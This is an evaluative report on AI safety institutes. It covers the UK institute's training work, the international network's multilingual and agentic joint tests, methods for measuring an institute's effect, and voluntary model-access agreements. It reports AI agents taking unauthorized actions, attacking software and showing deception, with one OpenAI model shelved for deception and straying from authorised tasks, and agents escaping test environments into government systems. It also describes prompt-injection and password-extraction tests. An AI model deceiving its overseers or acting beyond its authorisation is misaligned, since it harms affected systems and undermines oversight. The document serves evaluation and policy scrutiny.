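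The institute has offered established academics joint projects that usually last four to six months. AISI's *Academic Engagement*, written before the institute changed its name, gives three examples, with researchers at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. Two of them concerned unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Through these projects, the academics see what government testers need and the institute gets methods it lacks.

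Workshops reach more people but teach them less. At DEF CON 2024, a large hacking conference, the institute brought security specialists together to agree on the most pressing open problems in generative AI security, and published the results as a "problem book" for other researchers. Its staff also speak at other organisations' events, including in one talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, on the limits of capture-the-flag tests and the difficulty of building realistic networks. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, gave a guest lecture in a commercial course on evaluations, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025).

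Secondments are harder to trace. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to enable "expert talent transfers", but there seems to be no public record of how many people moved. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also runs a fellowship that places outside experts in its policy teams part-time for 12 months. Its brochure for the autumn 2026 group describes placements across the department, but these may not include any at the British institute.

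### Training officials

At the UK institute, Wallich and a colleague developed a training course that has reached more than 400 civil servants. This is the only public figure for how many people the institute has trained, and it comes from one of the course's creators. He cites the course as an example of giving officials a basic understanding of frontier AI and says demand was high. He does not say how long the course lasted or whether anyone tested the participants.

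The institute also ran several exercises and briefings in 2025 for national security bodies and other parts of government. Beaumont says these sessions helped teams plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. An exercise can teach more than a lecture because officials have to make decisions and see where their plans fail. However, the institute has not published what went wrong in these exercises or what anyone changed afterwards. There is even less information about training for regulators.

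The British government gets most of its AI training from outside its AI safety institute. DSIT's partnership with Google Cloud aims to train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital and AI skills by 2030. DSIT also hired a contractor to give free two-hour workshops on a new standard for the security of AI systems (Frazer-Nash Consultancy, *Free training opportunity in cyber security of AI systems*, 2026). This division of labour seems sensible, because many organisations can teach an official to use a chatbot or follow a standard, but few can explain from experience what a dangerous-capability test found and how far to trust it. Four hundred trainees could be enough if they are the people who read and act on such results.

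### Has anyone measured what people learned?

Neither the British nor the American institute appears to publish regular figures on how many people it trains, what skills they gain or what they do later. None of the 12 key indicators in DSIT's annual report measures the British institute's teaching. The heading that covers the institute has only one indicator, the share of adults who report coming across potentially harmful content online.

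The available figures mostly count how many people took part rather than what they learned. Four hundred people may have attended a course and forgotten it, and a contributor to Inspect may already have been an expert. Satisfaction surveys would not help much, because people can enjoy a course without learning anything they need.

A practical task would be a better measure for officials. Participants could read a short, invented evaluation report with a serious flaw, such as a claim based on ten tasks that one model is safer than another, and advise a minister on it. If more people apply than there are places, the institute could choose at random who takes the course first and give the same task to those still waiting. Suppose 200 people took the course and 200 waited, and 55% of the first group spotted the flaw compared with 40% of the second. That 15-point gap would have a standard error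 of about 5 points, making it convincing evidence that the course worked. The institute has already trained enough people to run such a trial. Repeating the task six months later would show whether the skill lasted.

Fellowships are too small for this, and the best applicants would probably do well anyway. The institute could instead track several years' fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place, and compare how many still work on AI safety and whether others use their research. To assess software, it could ask newcomers to build a test with and without the Playbook and have experts look for mistakes. The UK institute already runs randomised trials of what people can do with help from an AI model, so it has the skills to test its own teaching the same way.

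## What do other countries' institutes and their network add?

The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members other than the UK and the US have mostly contributed language skills, test materials and independent checks rather than early tests of frontier models.

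### The other institutes

The budgets in this table come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank CFG, and may have changed since. CFG could not determine the budget for Japan or France. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts how often each member ran AI models itself in the joint tests where its role is documented.

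| Member | Home and known funding | Ran models in joint tests | A concrete product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre; S$50 million set-up grant in 2022 | 3 of 3 | Advice on testing whole AI systems |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | 2 of 2 | Independent run of safety tests in Mandarin |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 1 of 2 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 |
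| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 1 of 2 | Data-leakage test with Singapore |
| France | INESIA, a grouping of existing public bodies | 1 of 2 | Advice on testing with few resources |
| EU | AI Office, in the European Commission; €46.5 million to set up | 1 of 2 | Cyber tests of AI agents with Britain and Australia |
| Canada | Federal innovation department; C$50 million for 2024–2029 | 0 of 2 | Paper on what evaluators should disclose |
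| Kenya | Permanent team, no documented computing power of its own | 0 of 2 | Ten test tasks on fraud |

All eight are active, but some are small. Adan and colleagues estimate from the order of names on one joint report that 12 of its authors came from Singapore, four each from Canada and Kenya, and three from France. Australia took part in both joint tests of 2025 before announcing its institute that November, so a country can contribute without having an institute. India announced an institute in January 2025 but was not a member of the network in July 2026.

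### The network

Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on AI safety science, and the network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. Before that meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to seek consensus on safety practices, especially on what a company's safety framework should contain. The network has since settled on the narrower subject of how to measure what AI can do.

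In late 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain took over as coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the new name as a sign of a longer-term emphasis on rigorous, comparable methods. Measurement is also easier to agree on than regulation. Members meeting in Canada decided to keep working together despite diverging national approaches, according to MLex's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*.

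Members meet to compare methods, often alongside large AI conferences, and write guidance together. They have also published three joint tests, all between November 2024 and July 2025. In the first, a pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The US institute ran one of these in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba.

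### Do safeguards work in other languages?

The second exercise, in February 2025, had a cybersecurity part and a larger multilingual part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the multilingual part. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An AI judge marked each response as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language then marked it too.

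On average, human raters judged 85% of one model's responses and 74% of the other's acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, and none by more than about 15 points. But the averages hid some serious weaknesses. Japan's institute, which ran the Japanese prompts, tested prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions. They succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, so testing only in English would have badly understated the risk.

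The AI judge's ratings differed from people's on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15% of Telugu ones, and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. These figures understate the problem because most responses were acceptable and easy to mark. In one set of 400 Japanese responses from the first model, people found 81 unacceptable, and the judge flagged 41 of those. For the second model, it flagged 11 of 30. It never rejected a response that people had accepted. Japan's team thought the judge showed promise for screening, but that seems generous because it missed more than half of the unacceptable responses across both models.

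The judge's most common mistake was to accept responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. It also missed some obvious failures. In a French test, a model that was supposed to protect the password "Delta012" output a reply that it could not reveal the password, but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012". The judge marked the attack as unsuccessful.

Translating a prompt can also change what it tests. One prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a breach of copyright, but Canadian testers pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Vij and colleagues concluded that testers should adapt prompts to each culture and try several AI judges before relying on one.

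### Fraud, leaks and cyber-attacks by agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Every member except the US took part, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe the results. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks put agents in three kinds of situation:

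- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page the agent reads contains a malicious instruction.
- The request is harmless but easy to handle badly. For example, the user asks the agent to post some tweets, and one of them contains a password.

The agents worked with simulated tools, so the institutes had to translate about 1,000 pieces of software as well as about 1,200 tasks. They also adapted some details. For example, Kenya's tasks mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service popular in East Africa, and the Hindi version replaced it with Airtel Money.

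One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other passed 23%. These rates measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Both models resisted malicious instructions hidden in files better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. Canada's testers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

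Two AI judges disagreed with human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The human markers also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a pass for each ambiguous task before testing starts. They also suggest reporting the three kinds of situation separately, since a single pass rate combines very different successes.

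Britain led the cyber part. The British, Australian and EU testers ran two open-weight models on 119 capture-the-flag tasks and changed one setting at a time. Small changes to the prompt or tools had little effect on success, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost nothing. The result for token limits was soon out of date, since the UK institute has found that newer models benefit from much larger budgets. Testers can still use the same method, which is to try several limits on a few tasks and choose one beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping.

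Reading the transcripts revealed faults in the tests. On one of the two sets of tasks, 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's showed signs of a problem with the test environment, such as a missing file. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. The published report is also inconsistent about which model did worse at higher temperature settings, which make output more random. It is the first model in the detailed analysis but the second in the summary.

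Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise by October 2026, but two members have continued on their own. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* explains that the third exercise had shown agents struggling with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) therefore built 12 more realistic tasks, such as setting up a new employee, to test for five kinds of leak. For instance, an agent might not recognise a password as sensitive or notice that a recipient works outside the organisation.

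### Key practices and open questions

In February 2026 the network published eight practices on which its members agree, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before running it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- set up the model to suit the purpose, which may be to find its best performance or its ordinary performance;
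- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- report uncertainty and make tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to this, but it is hard to do in practice. The network's own test of fraud and leaks used a single run for each model and language, and the published results do not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat it exactly.

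Members also listed five questions they had not settled. By July, three institutes had each published an answer to one of them, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises these answers. Canada's institute addresses what to share, and argues for as much openness as possible, except for details such as dangerous test questions and working jailbreaks. France's institute addresses what to prioritise, and recommends starting with the decision that a test will inform, then running cheap tests to see whether expensive ones are worthwhile. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. The other two questions are whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, and how flexible report templates should be.

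The network's first full guide, which NAAIMES completed that month, is more specific. It advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another, because tuning on the questions used for the final score inflates it. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning. That split works poorly for small benchmarks. A set of 40 tasks would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score, which could have a standard error of around 15 percentage points. NAAIMES notes that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentage.

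The guide covers only existing automated tests, mainly of what models can do. It leaves out building new tests, interpreting results, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and most of the problems specific to testing agents. It should help companies that are new to testing more than it helps the institutes, because many of the institutes' hardest problems are in the areas it omits. Members plan to work on agents next.

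### Agreements between two countries

Britain has also made agreements with individual countries. On 25 May 2026, UK AISI announced one with Australia's institute to work together on best practices in evaluation and share research findings. That agreement seems more modest than the British–American agreement of 2024, which also covered joint testing and shared access to models.

On 30 June, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on developing advanced AI safely and understanding its risks. Germany has no separate seat in the network, so the statement gives Britain a direct link to Germany that the network does not. It is too early to say what either arrangement has produced. The Singapore–Korea test is better evidence that two institutes can do useful work together without waiting for the other eight.

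### Are many institutes better than a few?

The strongest reason to have many institutes is that they can test AI models in more languages. Native speakers found failures that AI judges missed, and the judges were often least reliable in languages that large developers are likely to neglect. Sharing the work made the tests possible, since no single institute would easily have found people to check thousands of prompts in ten languages. But the benefit depends on which countries take part. The network tested Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member, and Singapore's institute wrote the analysis of the Hindi results.

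The evidence for common methods is weaker. The exercises gave members practical experience of the same problems, and some of the lessons, such as checking AI judges against human judgments, reappear in the later guidance. However, the guidance also relies heavily on earlier American and British work, so a smaller group might have been able to produce much of it.

Duplication has not been a serious problem in the joint tests. The institutes divided up the languages, and Japan and Australia repeated some of Singapore's tests to check whether the results depended on where the models ran. More effort would be wasted if every country tried to build its own version of the UK institute. Developers have little reason to give ten governments early access to a model, and some told CFG that they chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work. The joint tests mostly used open-weight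 models, which don't require such access.

A more serious weakness is that some members depend on others to run their tests. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada's institute running models either, so national wealth does not fully explain which institutes run the tests. The published reports do not show whether these institutes chose their roles or had no alternative.

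This record suggests that a network of specialists would work better than a few large institutes or ten institutes modelled on the British one. Small institutes can add a lot by testing open-weight models in their own languages and on local risks, as long as they can run the models themselves. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part. For small and medium-sized open-weight models, that would mostly mean paying for computing power. Kenya's institute could then repeat its fraud tasks whenever an important new model came out, without waiting for another joint exercise.

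## What would show that an institute works, and what does the record show?

An AI safety institute works if people suffer less harm from AI than they would have without it. Nobody can observe that difference directly, because nobody can see what would have happened without the institute. An evaluator can instead look for evidence at each step between the institute's budget and a reduction in harm.

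### From money to reduced harm

An output is something the institute produces, such as a test result or a guideline, while an outcome is a change in what other people do because of that output.

| Step | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The government provides money, staff and computing power | Spending; specialists hired |
| Outputs | The institute tests models, writes guidelines and advises officials | Models tested; flaws reported |
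| Outcomes at developers | Companies fix flaws or change their plans | Flaws fixed; releases delayed or changed |
| Outcomes elsewhere | Evaluators and companies follow guidelines, and ministers act on advice | Guidelines adopted; decisions that rest on the institute's findings |
| Reduced harm | Attacks and accidents become rarer or less serious | Incidents; the effort an attacker needs |

Britain's AI Security Institute lists £66 million in annual funding and priority access to a national computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. It has tested more than 30 models. These figures show that the institute is active, but not whether its work has any effect, because developers can ignore test results and ministers can accept good advice without acting on it.

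Evidence tends to get weaker further down the table, where it matters more. It is also uneven among outcomes. Many evaluators use Inspect, but there is much less evidence that written guidelines have changed what anyone does, and training figures mostly count participants.

The last step is the hardest to measure because a prevented attack leaves no trace. Trends in attacks don't help much either. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The number of reports, high or low, does not show whether the UK institute worked. AI models had improved and spread, and victims may have become better at recognising AI's part in an attack.

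Confidentiality makes the earlier steps hard to check too. An institute can't safely publish a jailbreak that still works, and a developer may not want customers to know how weak its safeguards were. Developers also test their own models and hire outside testers, so even without an institute, they would have learned of some of the flaws it finds.

### How many fixes are due to the institute?

Suppose an institute tests a new model before release and reports 30 flaws in the model's safeguards. The developer fixes 24 of them, but it would have found 16 of those itself before the release. That leaves 8 fixes due to the institute. This is the institute's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

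The first two numbers could easily appear in a press release. The third is an estimate of something that never took place, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Fixed flaws the developer would have found anyway | Fixes due to the institute | Share of the 24 fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 75% |
| 16 | 8 | 33% |
| 22 | 2 | 8% |

All three rows are consistent with a statement that the institute found 30 flaws and the developer fixed 24.

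An institute could estimate the missing number with sealed lists. Before sharing any results, the institute and the developer would each give a third party a list of the flaws they had found. If 16 of the 24 fixed flaws were already on the developer's list, the institute could take credit for at most the other 8.

The lists could also provide a rough estimate of how many flaws both sides missed, through a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the developer's list has 40 flaws, including 20 of the institute's 30. The developer seems to catch about two-thirds of all flaws, so the total would be about 60. The two lists together contain 50 different flaws, so about 10 would remain unfound. This assumes that the two sides search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both will find the obvious ones, so the number left is probably higher.

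Sealed lists would still make the institute look somewhat more useful than it is. The developer would have gone on testing until the release and might have found more of the flaws. It may also have tested less thoroughly because it expected the institute to check its work. But a developer may also test harder to avoid embarrassment in front of a government body, and neither list would show that benefit.

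The value of an institute's findings also depends on how soon others would have made them. If outside researchers would have reported 6 of the 8 remaining flaws within a month of release, the institute added a month of protection against those 6. The same findings would be worth far more for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once it is released.

A fix also does little good if an attacker can switch to another method, so the number of flaws fixed is probably a poor measure of protection. A more informative measure would be how long a skilled tester needs to break the safeguards before and after the fixes. UK AISI already measures expert effort, but it compared two different models, so its results cannot separate the effect of the institute's findings from that of the developers' own work.

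### The claim of dozens of flaws

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the UK institute "highly effective". As their first piece of evidence, they say it identified dozens of vulnerabilities by evaluating frontier models before release, citing the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, DSIT. In the report's performance chapters, DSIT credits the institute with running tests and securing access agreements with the major developers, but gives no number for flaws found or fixed.

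In the review of 2025, Beaumont, the institute's director at the time, used the word "dozens" more narrowly, writing that testing biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. This finding covers one kind of risk and two companies, and Beaumont did not say that all the testing took place before release.

The AI minister made a stronger claim about the fixes in a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, saying the institute had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* likewise says findings from the institute's tests strengthen safeguards, but neither source gives a figure.

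These accounts are not independent of each other, so repetition adds little to the evidence for the claim. Beaumont ran the organisation described, Narayan was a minister in the department it belongs to, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri were relying on that department.

The developers' own accounts are more useful. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the British and American institutes had found in its systems, and changes it had made in response. A company has little reason to invent flaws in its own products. These accounts are also some of the best public evidence that the US institute's testing has led to repairs rather than just published scores.

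But the companies are not neutral either, because cooperating with government testers makes them look responsible. They also choose which flaws to describe and when. The UK institute depends on their goodwill for access. Neither side gains much by announcing that a test found nothing new or that the developer ignored a result, so the public record probably leaves out the least successful cases.

The number of flaws an institute reports also depends on what it counts as a flaw. In the same paragraph as the dozens of vulnerabilities, Beaumont says an exercise with Grey Swan, a company that tests AI security, identified 62,000. A number that large almost certainly counts successful attacks rather than separate defects, since thousands of attacks can exploit the same weakness. An institute that reports flaws every year would need a stable definition, such as a weakness that requires its own fix.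 Otherwise it could double its apparent productivity by changing how it counts.

It seems safe to conclude that the UK institute has found real weaknesses and that developers have repaired some of them because the institute reported them. It is unknown whether the institute deserves credit for a few of these repairs or most of them, because nobody has published a figure equivalent to the 16 in the invented example.

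### When a developer holds back a model

A developer can also respond to a bad test result by delaying or cancelling a model's release. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

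The UK's AI Security Institute does not seem to deserve credit for this, because OpenAI acted on its own tests. On 28 September, the day Reuters ran the story, the institute published a finding that sounds much like the problem the Journal described, but it was about the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, that model carried out unauthorised attacks on software that others depend on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute also lost its early access to new American models for 17 days around that time, so it may never have tested GPT-6.1 Astra.

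A halted release is therefore not by itself evidence that an institute works. OpenAI would have to say that the institute's results affected its decision, or a record would have to show that the institute warned the company first. The institute could also have had an indirect effect, for instance if OpenAI's testers borrowed its methods, but that would need separate evidence. There seems to be no public case of a developer cancelling a release because of an institute's findings.

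Counting cancelled releases would be a bad measure of an institute's work, because a model may come out on time whether the developer fixes a problem the institute reported early or ignores the report. To tell these cases apart, a developer could record its planned release date and safeguards before it sees the institute's results, then record what it changed afterwards. An auditor could compare the two records without publishing either.

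### Advice to ministers

An institute can also reduce harm by changing what the government does. In April 2026, for example, two UK ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had once required rare expertise. The ministers cited the UK institute's tests of Anthropic's model Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*.

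This connects a particular test to a particular warning, which is unusually clear evidence that ministers used the test's results. But it is not known whether the warning led any company to improve its defences. The government could have found out cheaply by asking a sample of firms about their security before and after the letter.

The letter to the Prime Minister in November 2026 was far more prominent, and its effect is harder to isolate. The main events were these:

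- In September, Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.
- On 18 November, a House of Commons committee published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.
- In the last full week of November, a cyber-attack that Burnham thought AI had assisted forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline.
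- On 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
- On 29 November, the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham their letter.
- On 30 November, Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, and his office published it.

The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate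 for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

That last judgement is probably the most valuable part of the letter. A developer has commercial reasons not to stress that its safety methods may fail on its next model, and few other officials have the technical knowledge to reach that conclusion.

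The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Burnham's response. He created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international agreement on four principles: people should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the group's next meeting in Miami. He also wrote to the MPs the same day, in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

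It is unclear how much of this was due to the letter. Burnham received it only a day before he spoke. He had made his G20 promise two months earlier and had called Amodei and Hassabis the day before the date on the letter. He is unlikely to have settled on a Cabinet committee and four international principles overnight. More likely, the institute's staff had already given him similar advice in private, and the letter set it out in a form he could quote.

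Burnham told MPs that his intervention was prompted by the institute, by conversations with leading developers, and by talks with other leaders. Some of the developers had told him that they were worried too and that governments needed to act. A Prime Minister's account is better evidence of the institute's influence than the institute's own would be, although politicians also like to cite experts to support what they already want to do.

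The Commons committee can also claim some of the credit. Eleven days before the directors wrote their letter, it concluded that frontier models were advancing faster than the ability to manage their risks. It also listed the lack of independent verification and mandatory incident reporting among its ten gaps, and both subjects appear in Burnham's principles. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that the principles echoed many of those in its report.

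The institute probably influenced the Prime Minister, but mostly before 29 November and along with others. Its clearest effect may be on the wording and timing of the announcement. So far the result is a new committee and a proposal to other governments. Whether either will reduce harm depends on what the committee decides and what the G20 agrees to in 2027.

The directors had stressed how uncertain it was that AI would improve itself without human involvement, but some of that caution was lost within a day. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times attributed to their letter a statement that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript published by Byrne shows that this was Burnham's own comment, made between two quotations. An institute that advises ministers should probably publish its advice when they use it, as happened here, so that anyone can compare the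 advice with what is said about it.

If the directors are wrong about the danger, their influence could also lead the government to direct money and political effort to the wrong place. An institute has some incentive to stress risks, because concern about them brings it more work, as it did in this case. That incentive is a reason to check the directors' record over time, though not a reason to think they exaggerated.

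An institute would be easier to evaluate if it made predictions that could turn out wrong. A statement that capabilities "could" advance faster than people's ability to control them is compatible with almost any future. The institute could instead give, say, a 30% chance that a model will complete a specified research project without human help by the end of 2027. After a few dozen such forecasts, an evaluator could check whether the events it gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time.

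### The October 2026 measures

Seven weeks before Burnham's announcement, the government published a set of measures against AI risks in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The institute was one of the bodies that issued it, but its role varies from measure to measure.

The most impressive number comes from two pilot projects that used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government computer systems. The government planned to expand the pilots, but they had little to do with the institute's testing of AI models. The vulnerabilities were in ordinary software and networks, whereas the dozens that Beaumont described were in the safeguards of AI models. Adding the two counts together would greatly exaggerate what the institute's tests have achieved. The institute may have advised on the pilots, but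 that would be a different kind of contribution.

The Cabinet Office gives the institute a direct role in two other measures. The institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, which is its normal work and would presumably have happened without the announcement. It was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The institute's influence on this second measure is more plausible, because few other public bodies have studied how agents behave when they break their limits.

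The government also said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, to protect hospitals and other essential services from AI systems that escape human oversight. It would also look for ways to identify and report near misses, and would later announce support for technology that verifies developers' claims. The institute has worked on loss of control for years, so it may well have helped get the subject included. But the Commons committee notes that by then AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems, which could have persuaded ministers to act without any help from the institute.

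Most of these measures were still plans in October. The announcement mainly uses the verbs "explore", "consider" and "look at", and Narayan could only urge companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. A fair test would be to check in a year which plans had become law or working procedures, and whether the institute's evidence had influenced their details.

### Harm that an institute causes

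An assessment of an institute's effect must also count any harm it does, such as the 2026 incident in the UK institute's own cyber tests. Agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorized actions, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. The institute had given the agents wide freedom, and they could reach outside systems. Some of them also showed signs of deception, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

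What the institute learned from the incident may help others avoid the same mistake. But an institute that gets credit for discovering that agents are dangerous should also be held responsible for letting them loose. A fair assessment would compare the risk its tests create with the risk they remove. A single incident is little evidence of how those risks compare, so the institute would need to count near misses in its tests as well as actual incidents.

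Testing also has some less visible drawbacks. Developers' engineers spend time supporting the tests, and a useful model may come out later. Neither drawback seems large next to a serious attack, but they could outweigh the benefits of a test that only repeats what the developer has already done.

### Has anyone independent checked?

No independent audit or evaluation of the British or American institute's results seems to have attracted public attention. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who praise the UK institute, do not cite one. They rely on DSIT's annual report, an announcement by the institute, and an account of its hiring by the civil service's recruitment regulator. The regulator is outside the department, but its account covers how the institute recruits people rather than what they achieve.

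The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, examines the department as a whole. Its *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) covers matters such as the department's spending, which was £735.5 million below its estimate that year. An overview on this scale is unlikely to show whether the institute works, because the institute's £66 million a year is less than half a percent of the £15.5 billion that DSIT and its public bodies spent in 2025–26.

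DSIT's published information about its internal oversight does not show how well the institute works either. In 2025–26 the department's board met twice and its audit and risk committee met four times, and the institute is not on the published list of main subjects for either body. Officials may well review the institute's work privately, but DSIT publishes no indicator of the institute's performance, so readers cannot check the department's description of it as the world's leading government capability in its field.

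Parliament has come closest to scrutinising the institute from outside. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute an internationally recognised centre of expertise and its work "invaluable". But its main concern was the gaps in Britain's legal framework, rather than how many flaws developers had fixed because of the institute. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained to Henry de Zoete that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The institute had an incident to deal with that summer, but it asks the public to trust results it can't publish, so it should make time for the MPs who oversee it.

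Secrecy makes an audit harder, but auditors with security clearance could inspect confidential findings and publish only totals. For each flaw, the institute would record how serious it was, when the institute told the developer, whether the developer already knew, when the developer fixed it, and whether the fix still worked when retested. The auditors could then report how many important repairs were probably due to the institute without describing any jailbreaks.

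A small trial could give even better evidence. Institutes can't test every safeguard on every model, so an institute could sometimes choose at random among those that seem equally important. Suppose it chose 20 of 40 safeguards across several models and tested them before release. An independent team would then spend a day attacking each of the 40. If the team broke 8 of the tested safeguards (40%) and 14 of the others (70%), the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15. This would be fairly good evidence that the institute's tests made safeguards stronger, beyond any improvements from problems the developers found on their own. The trial would understate the benefit if lessons from one safeguard led a developer to improve others, as they might.

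Neither method would show how much harm the institute had prevented outside the laboratory. To measure that, evaluators would need reliable records of incidents and near misses. When asked in a parliamentary question in March 2026 how the institute received systematic information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure, Narayan replied that close collaboration with industry allowed information to be shared, but did not name a reporting system. The near-miss reporting that the government began to consider in October could warn officials about new dangers and give them some of the data they need to judge whether the institute is reducing those dangers.

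## Can an institute do its job without legal powers or political independence?

An AI safety institute can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. In 2026, the UK institute temporarily lost early access to new American models. That same year, the US centre lost two directors in about three months, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments.

### What voluntary agreements give and withhold

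OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the US institute in August 2024, promising it access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements build on the earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's instructions.

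The value of such an agreement depends on its terms:

- **Which models?** The announcement does not list any, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has left one out. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.
- **How early?** The agreements provide for testing before release, but the announcement sets no minimum period. Access only a few days before launch would leave little time to find a problem and almost none to fix it.
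- **How deep?** Developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and testing can happen in classified settings.
- **Who may publish?** The announcement mentions sharing information and improving products, but no right to publish results. The centre had released only a handful of assessments by then, so it was already keeping most of its 40 evaluations private.

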